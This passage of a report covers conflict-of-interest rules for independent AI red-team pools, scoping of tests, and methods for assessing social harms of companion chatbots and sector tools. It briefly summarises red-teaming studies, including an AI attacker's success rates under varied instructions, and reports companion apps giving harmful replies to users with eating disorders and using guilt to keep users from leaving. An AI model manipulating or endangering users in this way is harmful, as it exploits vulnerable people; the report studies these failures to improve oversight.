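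OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and, according to Fortune (2025), apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper on 20 December, but few people noticed until a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, as reported by The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

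Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake by not being more open, and that the contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, but not all.

OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its funding. Readers had assumed that secrecy kept the problems from AI companies, but OpenAI, whose o3 model had the record score, held many of them. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong. However, outsiders could no longer rule out either possibility from the benchmark's design and had to take OpenAI's word.

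Epoch AI had also disclosed the tie in two stages. It acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its December announcement hadn't explained who owned the problems or who could see them. It promised that in future it would tell the public and all contributors about industry funding and data access from the outset.

A declaration has to cover what the developer receives as well as what it pays. No member should sign a contract that forbids them to disclose who is paying, because they could not then make an honest declaration.

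### A declaration form

The following form would suit a pool that serves several developers. The look-back periods are a matter of judgement. The three-year period matches a member's term in the pool, while the question about jobs goes back five years because friendships tend to last longer than business relationships.

| What the member declares | Period | What the organiser publishes |
|---|---|---|
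| Fees, grants and gifts from any AI developer, or from a company that owns more than 5% of one | Last 3 years | The payer, and the share of income as a band: under 10%, 10–25% or over 25% |
| Free or discounted use of models, at list price, and what it was for | Last 3 years | The developer, with the value counted in the band above |
| Shares and options in developers, and funds that hold them | Now | The company, and whether the holding is direct or indirect |
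| Jobs at a developer | Last 5 years | Employer and dates |
| Job applications, offers and approaches | Now | Nothing, though the member stands aside |
| Advice on a model's design, safeguards or tests | Last 3 years | Client and subject |
| Funders who supply over 10% of income, and any stakes they are known to hold in developers | Last 3 years | Funder and stake |
| Contracts with regulators or other public bodies | Last 3 years | The body and the subject |
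| A partner, close relative or housemate who works for a developer or owns part of it | Now | "Family tie", with the company's name |
| Anything the developer gets from the member's work, such as ownership of test questions | Now | A short description |
| Any contract term that limits what the member may declare or publish | Now | The restriction |

In her short public entry, Ruth would declare that she earns more than 25% of her income from her main client, holds no shares, and needs the client's approval to publish anything about its models. Readers could then see why her report on that client's chatbot needs checking.

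The organiser's conflicts officer and a reviewer from outside the pool should both read the full form. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Fathom's article that an evaluator can't simply assert its independence and that someone outside the relationship has to confirm it. Developers should see only the published part, since a developer could use a list of members' debts to its rivals, or of members looking for work.

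Developers can still help to check the forms. Once a year, each could give the organiser a list of its payments, credits and job offers to anyone in the pool. If the list covers every member, the request doesn't reveal who will be on the next team. The organiser can then compare the list with the forms, remind a member who forgot a $3,000 speaking fee, and require an explanation from one who hid a $90,000 contract. Drug companies in the US similarly report their payments to doctors to a public database called Open Payments.

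Members should update the form every January, again when the organiser draws them for a test, and within five working days of any change. They should also update it one year after the test, which would reveal a job or contract given as a reward.

An acquisition can suddenly give a tester a commercial tie to a developer. On 9 March 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose tools red-team applications built on language models, for an undisclosed price. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted the tools and that it would build them into Frontier, its platform for AI agents at work. When such a sale closes, the acquired firm's testers become the developer's employees.

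Ordinary staff seldom know that their company is for sale, so its managers must be the ones to report it. They can tell the conflicts officer in confidence once serious talks begin. A tester who only uses the firm's software has a weaker tie. OpenAI said it would keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version, and anyone can inspect that code. Even so, a team using it to attack a rival's model should make sure no results go to the tool's owner.

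### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosing a commercial tie does not necessarily make it harmless. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether it does in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and guessed how much money each held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could study the jars up close, suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

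Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with a reason to exaggerate suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about that reason, and about $24 when they did. The guessers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it.

Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and that they may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. The second explanation is more worrying for red-teaming. Ruth might feel less guilty about rating a serious flaw "moderate" if she has stated on the first page of her report who pays her.

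Results from later experiments are more mixed. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, 2013) found no clear effect. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could also punish bad advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many avoided one when they knew they would have to disclose it.

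None of these studies involved testing an AI model. Readers of a red-team report don't meet the tester in person, and a second team can rerun the attacks, so disclosure probably does less harm here than it did in the coin study. The last two findings are the most useful to an organiser, namely that a public declaration may discourage testers from taking on new ties and that it works better when it has consequences.

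### Five responses to a declared tie

**Publishing** the tie is enough when it is small or distant, such as an index fund holding or a modest fee from two years ago. This lets the expert stay involved with almost no downside.

The organiser can also **limit the tester's role**. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work on one narrow technical task while somebody else leads. The former employee might explain how a filter works, but would not rate the findings or write the conclusions. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. This arrangement could suit a tester who also advises a competitor.

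**Recusal** means standing aside from one test while staying in the pool. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires it of any staff member with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Recusal should be the normal response to direct shareholdings, ongoing job talks, a close relative at the developer, or heavy dependence on its fees. In a pool of reasonable size it causes little disruption, and it avoids an argument about whether someone could have stayed objective.

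**Divesting** lets a tester who owns shares in a developer sell them and stay on as an expert. But shares in private companies are hard to sell at short notice, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and several large developers have been private for most of their history. A tester who sells after finding a serious flaw may also be trading on inside information, so she has to sell before she learns anything about the model. If she can't, she should stand aside.

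**Exclusion** from the whole pool should be rare. The pool's grounds for removal already cover members who join a developer or hide a tie, and most other ties affect only one company's tests.

Former employees of a developer also need a cooling-off period before testing its systems, as do testers who want to join a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend one in both directions but don't say how long it should last. US law provides a one-year precedent. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A pool could bar former employees from their old company's tests for 12 months and limit their roles in those tests for the following year. Stopping testers from taking a job with the developer afterwards is harder, but the organiser can make members promise not to negotiate one during a test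 and can publish the names of those who join the developer within a year.

### Existing rules

Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the group behind AEF-1 as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. These organisations wrote the standard for themselves. Its full title describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", and one of its co-authors is Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, the group at the centre of the FrontierMath dispute. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their methods.

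SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped write the standard and has published how it applies it. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it says which in every public report. It gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work. It also withholds some test questions from everyone outside the organisation and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. If a company had trained a model on the other questions, the model would probably do worse on the withheld ones, so readers have to take less on trust than they did with FrontierMath.

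Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies whose systems they test. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate and refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free tokens to use their models. A fee for a stated job is easy to declare and doesn't leave the evaluator owing a favour, while an evaluator that takes no fee has no contract to lose. Apollo's policy depends on having enough clients that it can give one up, and METR's policy depends on generous donors.

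Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter rules than AEF-1's duty to disclose. They say lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit and should disclose indirect holdings, and other team members should disclose any equity. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. In other industries, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. They also want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

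Two European laws offer templates for conflict-of-interest rules, although neither covers testers hired by AI developers. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act governs the yearly audits of very large online platforms. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The article doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one platform. The AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to publish their declarations of interests, and makes the AI Office responsible for managing conflicts.

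Government advice to evaluators is looser. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's government department for innovation and industry, lists conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures evaluators should make. Readers can then decide whether they need further independent testing. The post does not suggest limiting the conflicts themselves.

### A worked example

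Tarn is an invented testing company with an income of $6.0 million a year. One developer pays it $0.9 million, which is 0.9 ÷ 6.0 = 15%. The same developer gives it model credits worth $0.6 million. If Tarn counts them as income, they belong in both the developer's contribution and the total:

(0.9 + 0.6) ÷ (6.0 + 0.6) = 1.5 ÷ 6.6 = 23%

The developer now wants Tarn to test its next model.

| Rule | What follows for Tarn |
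|---|---|
| AEF-1 | It can do the test if it discloses its financial dependence and its fee doesn't depend on the results |
| SecureBio's principles | It can do the test, and states in its public report that the developer paid |
| Apollo Research's norms | The fee is acceptable at market rate; the credits are doubtful unless they are part of the contract |
| METR's practice | It would have to give up the $0.9 million but could keep the credits |
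| 10% benchmark | It is too dependent, with or without the credits |
| 15% benchmark | It is exactly at the limit on fees alone, and well over it with the credits |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | It can do the test if all the money was for testing, but not if some of it paid for advice on the same safeguards in the past year |
| EU scientific panel | Its staff would be unlikely to count as independent of every provider |

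A pool needs rules on both what the money was for, as in Article 37, and how much there was, as in the benchmarks. For example, Tarn could pass a 10% test with a $50,000 consulting contract and still be checking its own work.

The benchmarks can also be applied in more than one way. They use a firm's fees, so donations don't count. If $1.5 million of Tarn's income came from donors, the developer's share of its fees would be 0.9 ÷ 4.5 = 20% before counting any credits. Tarn could fairly argue that only the $0.2 million of credits it used for other research should count, because it used the other $0.4 million to test the developer's own models. That would give 1.1 ÷ 6.2, or about 18%.

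The organiser can decide what to count by asking what Tarn would lose if the developer stopped working with it. Suppose each employee costs $150,000 a year. Losing the fees would then mean cutting six jobs. Tarn would also have to buy the $0.2 million of credits it uses for research, which brings the total to about seven jobs. It would no longer need credits to test that developer's models, so the organiser should leave those out.

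Getting below a limit can take years. Even with all the credits counted, Tarn could reach 15% by cutting its fees from this developer to $0.3 million, but it might not be able to afford a proper test on that amount. Otherwise, its income from other sources would have to grow from $5.1 million to $8.5 million. This supports the case for a higher limit in AI, at least for now.

A workable rule for the pool would use the bands on the declaration form. If a firm's share is below 10%, the organiser publishes the tie. Between 10% and 25%, the firm can supply specialists but can't lead the team or rate its findings, and above 25% it takes no part in the test. Tarn falls in the middle band whether its share is 15%, 18% or 23%, so the argument over credits doesn't need settling. Ruth takes no part in her main client's tests.

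A limit on income from each client can still leave a tester dependent on the industry as a whole. If five developers each paid Tarn $0.9 million, it would get 75% of its income from companies that build AI, though each would supply only 15%. That is safer than relying on one company, because Tarn could survive losing a client. But it would still have a reason to avoid a reputation for harsh reports, so the organiser should publish the combined figure too.

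### Would strict rules leave too few experts?

Many skilled testers have ties to developers, so excluding everyone with such ties could leave a pool that is independent but unable to find many problems. A weak test could do more harm than a biased one, because the developer could present the lack of findings as proof of safety.

Brundage and colleagues bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity, and they let recent employees work as subcontractors. Any departure from normal practice should come with a justification that readers can easily find.

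The pool calculation from earlier shows how much a graded approach can help. With six experts in each of eight fields, and 40% of them ineligible, the chance of finding two eligible people in every field was 72%. Suppose half of those ties need only publication or a limited role, so that 20% of the experts have to stand aside. The chance for one field becomes:

1 − 0.2⁶ − (6 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵) = 0.9984

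For all eight fields, the probability is 0.9984⁸, or about 99%. Without recruiting anyone, the organiser gets nearly the same improvement as from expanding the pool from 48 people to 80. Shared employers or funders would lower the probability.

Limits on the roles of people with ties can be evaded. A lead with no ties might sign a report that a former employee of the developer had planned and written. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't think it invalidates the rule, since a lead can sign off on someone else's work under any system. They cite research finding that requiring the lead auditor's signature improved the results of British financial audits. A red-team organiser can add a short record of who chose the attacks, who ran them and who rated the findings. If one person with a declared tie did all three, their role wasn't limited in practice.

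To increase the supply of experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. They admit that this raises the revolving-door problem again, because many of these people will later want jobs at AI companies. A student who hopes to work for a developer some day has a weaker tie than one with an interview scheduled, and the form should require only the student with the interview to stand aside.

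In a few fields, perhaps only one or two people in the world can do the test, and they all have serious commercial ties. The organiser can then use one of them in a limited role, publish the reason, and have someone from a neighbouring field rate the findings. If the only available expert built the safeguard under test, it is better to leave that safeguard out of the test and say in the report that nobody independent has tested it.

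## Setting the scope: dangerous capabilities and effects on society

The scope of a team's mandate lists what the team will examine, and the rest of the mandate covers access and reporting. Leaving a safeguard out of a test because nobody independent can examine it is a decision about scope. Ruth Adler's scope covered only a chatbot's safeguards on virus work.

### Writing the scope

A scope should name the system and version, the harms to look for, the people who would suffer them, and the evidence that would count as a finding. It should also list what the test leaves out and why. "Test the chatbot for biological risks" does almost none of this. For Ruth's test, the organiser might write:

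| Part of the scope | Wording |
|---|---|
| System and version | The chatbot in the phone app, build of 3 March, with web search, memory and all safeguards on |
| Harm | Help that would take a novice further towards growing a dangerous virus than a search engine would |
| Who suffers it | The public, if a patient user with no laboratory training misuses the chatbot |
| Evidence | A full log of the conversation, which two virologists, rating it separately, both judge to be accurate and useful to a novice |
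| Left out | Chemical weapons, because another team is testing for them; Mandarin, because no virologist in the pool speaks it; the version sold to laboratories, because the developer refused access |

A finding about the March version of an AI system may be wrong by May. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A red-team scope can list the changes that would require a new test, such as giving the system another tool or loosening a filter.

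How to test for social harms depends on who might be harmed. This hardly matters with a virus, since anyone could catch it. But a cheerful reply about skipping lunch is harmless to most adults and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and testers who don't have that person in mind will let it pass.

Deciding in advance what counts as evidence of a flaw prevents arguments later. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, says that red-teaming works better when everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw. A scope that covers unfair answers therefore has to define fairness.

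How readers should react to an exclusion depends on the reason for it. A gap in the pool's languages is for the organiser to fix, but a developer's refusal to supply the laboratory version should make readers wonder what a test of it would have found.

The instructions that testers receive also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms with criteria for each. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions and had an AI model use them to attack five other models 22,500 times. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions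 included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

Human testers may respond differently from the AI attacker in this experiment. Even if they don't, dropping definitions to get more successes would be a mistake, because the tester and the developer would then disagree about what counts as a success. A sensible organiser would give some testers a broad instruction and others a very specific one, and publish both instructions with the results.

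### How a narrow scope can satisfy a promise

A developer that promises "independent experts will red-team every major model before release" can keep that promise by having them test one version of each model for three days, in English, for one kind of harm. The developer can then truthfully write in the system card that independent experts red-teamed the model, and most readers will imagine much more extensive testing.

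Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which could apply to Ruth's client:

- The company gives her its best-behaved model, while a version customised for a business client has weaker filters.
- It changes the filters or adds a tool after she finishes.
- She tests one conversation at a time, but a user could split a forbidden task across several.
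- The app is secure, but the model's weights are poorly guarded. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards she tested.

None of this requires bad faith, since people tend to examine whatever is easiest. The number of versions alone makes a complete test difficult. If a developer offers a model in two sizes and four products, each with memory on or off, there are 16 combinations that could behave differently, and a team that attacks only one may miss problems in the others.

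Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. A red team can rarely do that, but the organiser can stop the developer from choosing the easiest target. The developer should list every version in use, including internal ones. The organiser should choose from that list and draft the scope, and the developer can correct factual errors. It also helps to leave testers perhaps a fifth of their time for anything that looks suspicious, in scope or not, and to let them say in the report where the scope stopped them from following a lead.

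### Three views of what outside tests should cover

The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice focused on severe risks. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. It tests whether a new model has reached a threshold, adds safeguards if so, and then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says outside testers are most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold or when the safeguards are new.

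The Forum doesn't argue against testing for other harms, but there is a reasonable case for giving severe risks priority. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could do enormous and irreversible damage, specialists already have methods for testing them, and developers can use thresholds to decide from the results whether to release a model. Skilled testers are also scarce. The main drawback is that a model can stay below every threshold and still harm many people in ordinary use.

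Brundage and colleagues would cover more. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and "emergent social phenomena". The last includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that AI causes or enables, and encouragement of self-harm. They include a risk if a company's action or inaction can be directly linked to the harm. This criterion leaves out slow changes such as society-wide loss of skills, although they don't object to auditing for those.

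They checked their list against the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every case that involved both the most capable general-purpose systems and very significant harm, a scope that excludes accidents with self-driving cars, for example. This is useful support, but the database contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported. They also found that the California and New York laws, which focus on catastrophes, leave out the social category entirely, while the EU Code and company policies cover part of it.

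The third view comes from Singh and colleagues, who argue that employees of a technology company shouldn't decide alone what counts as harm. They object that the public usually gets to test only finished systems, when it is too late to influence the design. They want red-teaming to become a continuing public inquiry that also examines the organisation behind a model and the society that will use it.

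Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft Research, support this view in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* by comparing AI to social media. Early platforms relied on their own engineers to judge harmful posts, and these engineers often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. They warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake. But asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, so instead of simply handing the job to the people affected, they call for more research into who makes these judgements and under what conditions.

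Public inquiry is slow and may not give a company the clear answer it needs before a launch. People affected by a harm can also disagree about it. But if only engineers draw up the list of harms, it will probably reflect their own experience.

The three views can be combined, because the Forum mainly describes how to test for severe risks, while Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define the other risks. The main conflict is over money and time. An organiser could start from the four categories, use thresholds for the severe risks, and consult the people affected before defining the social harms. If the budget won't cover everything, the organiser should state in the scope that some harms went untested for lack of money, not because they were judged unimportant.

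### Which harms red-teaming can find

A red team may be unable to test for a social harm even if it is in scope. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers and explains them using misinformation as an example.

- **Capability** is what the system itself does, such as whether a chatbot produces false statements.
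- **Human interaction** is what happens to the people who use it. Whether they believe a false statement depends on who they are and how the app presents it.
- **Systemic impact** is the effect on society, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in news that people used to share.

Red-teaming mostly tests the capability layer. It can also measure how much effort a malicious user needs, which is one aspect of human interaction. Ruth's forty messages are one such measurement. But a red team that gets a chatbot to invent a scandal about a mayor hasn't shown that voters would believe it, let alone that it would change an election.

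Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most dealt with capability and that evaluations of the other two layers were rare. Many more models and tests have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about the balance in 2026, but the distinction between the layers still holds.

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop for researchers, officials, lawyers and industry representatives to inform the British government before its AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants found red-teaming useful for known and medium-term risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. Participants also thought that any legal mandate should require broad risk management rather than focus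 on one method, such as red-teaming.

Friedler and colleagues are more hopeful that red-teaming with broad public participation, alongside other methods, can reveal failures nobody expected. The 2023 DEF CON event was a poor test of this idea because its more than 2,200 participants worked from the organisers' fixed list of harms. An exercise that gave participants more freedom might do better.

Giving red-teamers more freedom would do little to reveal chronic harms, which build up slowly. Suppose a companion chatbot makes 1% of its users emotionally dependent within two months. Twenty red-teamers who attack it for a week will probably see no sign of this. If all twenty instead used it as ordinary customers for two months, the chance that at least one would become dependent is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and even then nobody could tell whether the chatbot was the cause.

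### User studies, incident reports and field monitoring

**User studies** can show whether a chatbot causes a slow harm, if they compare its users with similar people who don't use it. They need to be large when the harm is uncommon. Suppose 2% of people in the comparison group become dependent on some app or pastime, and 3% of the chatbot's users do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

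(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Few studies are that large. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Trials of this size can still detect shifts in average scores. OpenAI and MIT registered the research questions in advance and used established questionnaires for loneliness and emotional dependence, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

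People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time socialising. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants partly chose how much they used it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. OpenAI's involvement in the study is also a potential conflict of interest.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a better comparison. Participants spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 people. In the four weeks afterwards, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A trial this small and short can't rule out harm to a vulnerable minority, but without the word-game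 group, the researchers might have mistaken an ordinary habit for a danger specific to companion apps.

Incident reports are useful for finding harms that nobody thought to test for, so an organiser should read them before writing the scope. However, they are a poor measure of how common a harm is. An app with thirty complaints isn't necessarily more harmful than one with ten, because it may have more users. Gradual harms, such as a user slowly ceasing to see friends, may never appear in an incident database.

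**Field monitoring** means tracking how people use a system after its release. It could show how often users mention suicide, how the chatbot replies, and whether the replies get worse after an update. Independence is difficult because the developer holds the data and can decide what to count. A scope can require the developer to give outside analysts agreed figures every month, with personal details removed, and to let them check how it produced those figures.

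### How well current evaluations cover social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of what developers and outsiders report. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers writing about their own models, and 20 contained results from both.

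The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 enough detail to understand the results in context. To check the scoring, two people independently scored a sample of 390 items. The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

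Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The next table shows, for each kind of impact, the share of release reports that left it out and the number of third-party scores the team recorded.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
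| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The two averages aren't quite comparable. A release report received a zero for every subject it left out, but a third-party paper on bias wasn't scored on privacy. At least 873 of the 1,522 developer scores in the study's tables were zeros. If the average of 0.77 covers all 1,522, the remaining scores average about (0.77 × 1,522) ÷ (1,522 − 873) = 1.8. So when developers did report on a subject, they were still less thorough than outsiders, but most of the gap comes from subjects they didn't mention.

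Some of these omissions look deliberate. Developers' reporting on their environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much energy it used or how it treated its data workers.

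The average for new releases rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, but the later figure covers only 11 models. Although the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, its searches ended in October 2025, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues also limited the study to properties of the models themselves. They deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as trust, inequality and jobs, because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven subjects without having checked whether its chatbot makes users lonelier.

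### A scope for a companion chatbot

Fern is a fictional app that acts as a friend or partner to adults. Its developer wants an independent test before releasing version 6. Before writing the scope, the organiser talks to users, a few parents, and clinicians who treat eating disorders.

The test covers the app as customers get it, in both free and paid versions, with memory on. The test accounts need some history, because companion apps often respond differently to new and familiar users. The people at risk include adults with depression or eating disorders, and teenagers who get past the age check. The organiser then chooses a method for each question.

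| Question | Method | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Does Fern encourage self-harm or extreme dieting? | Red-teaming | Logs that two clinicians separately rate as harmful |
| Can a 14-year-old get past the age check? | Red-teaming | An adult tester, posing as a 14-year-old, opens an account |
| Can one user extract another's secrets? | Red-teaming | Fern reveals a private fact planted in a second test account |
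| Does Fern pressure people who say goodbye? | Red-teaming | The share of 200 goodbyes that meet with guilt or pleading |
| Does that pressure keep people in the app? | User study | Longer sessions than with a neutral goodbye |
| Does Fern make people lonelier or more dependent? | User study over several months | A worse change in questionnaire scores than in a comparison group |
| How often do real users in distress get a harmful reply? | Field monitoring | The monthly rate, checked by outside analysts |
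| What harms has everyone missed? | Incident reports and open sessions with users | A pattern of similar complaints |
| Do companion apps change how a generation forms relationships? | Left out | A study of one app can't answer this |

A published study of Replika shows the kind of result the first red-teaming question could produce. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had an AI model play nine invented users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description for each. The simulated users made small talk with Replika to build up a history, then took it through 25 risky scenarios. Another AI model classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about making up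 for what they had eaten.

Those are serious failures, but the researchers chose the scenarios for their risk, so the share of Replika's replies to real users that are harmful may not be 15%. Suppose red-teamers find the same rate in Fern. If 1% of its real conversations resemble the scenarios, those conversations would produce about 1.5 harmful replies in every thousand, or about 15 if the share is 10%. The red team can't tell which is closer, so the scope also needs field monitoring.

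Clinicians need a common scale for rating the logs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a scale from 1 to 10 for self-harm. A score of 1 means the reply discourages self-harm and promotes safety, and a score of 10 means the chatbot endorses self-harm or repeatedly fails to respond to signs of danger. The organiser might count a reply as a finding if both clinicians rate it 7 or higher. The framework also rates whether a chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence. Red-teamers can test for this, but finding out whether users become dependent requires a user study.

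The two questions about goodbyes pair the methods in the same way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when people tried to leave. The tactics also increased engagement among the general public. Without the second result, the developer could dismiss the tactics as harmless play-acting.

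Unlike red-teaming, a study lasting several months usually can't finish early enough to influence whether the launch goes ahead. The organiser could ask the developer to release version 6 to a limited group first, and to agree in advance what it will change if dependence rises by a stated amount.

The organiser should publish the whole table, including the questions that no red-teamer will work on. Otherwise the developer could announce that Fern had passed independent red-teaming, and customers might assume that somebody had checked whether Fern makes people lonelier.

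## Testing for particular sectors

Fern's developer controls the whole app, but many AI systems reach people through another organisation. A hospital might buy a tool that summarises patients' records, or a bank might put a chatbot on its mortgage page. The model behind either product may have passed a thorough general red-team test and still cause harm that the test could not have found.

Some errors are visible only to people who do the job. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a woman with chest pain whose heart tracing lacked the usual sign of one type of heart attack. GPT-4 ruled that type out. A clinical reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear, so a later tracing might show it. A microbiologist could easily have missed that error.

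How much damage an error does depends on what people do with it. Suppose a hospital's tool writes 10,000 discharge summaries a month and 2% of them, or 200, contain a serious mistake. If doctors catch 90% of the mistakes, 20 get through, but if they are rushed and catch only half, 100 do. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this difference. Mistakes in medical records also spread when text is copied. Chang and colleagues cite research that attributed 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large urban medical centres to copying and pasting.

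The hospital in this example is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. It decides which records the tool can read, who checks the summaries and how much time they have, and the model's developer may not know any of these details.

### Who should commission the test

Whoever controls the setting should normally commission the test, because they can supply realistic conditions and change them afterwards.

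| Situation | Who controls the setting | Who should commission the test |
|---|---|---|
| People ask a developer's own chatbot how to vote | The developer | The developer, through an independent pool, or a public body or charity if it won't |
| A bank builds a mortgage chatbot on a developer's model | The bank | The bank, with a contractual right to the developer's help |
| A supplier sells one record-summarising tool to forty hospitals | The supplier controls the tool, and each hospital its own workflow | The hospitals together for the tool, and each hospital for its workflow |

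A deployer can't fix every problem without the developer's help. If a tool misreads medical abbreviations, a hospital can add a check or stop using the tool, but only the developer can retrain the model. The hospital should get the developer to agree to help before signing the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

### Medicine

Chang and colleagues organised what they describe as the first clinical red-teaming event for language models. The 80 participants were clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work, such as planning treatment, summarising notes and replying to patients. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the answers again for danger to patients, breaches of privacy, factual errors and bias.

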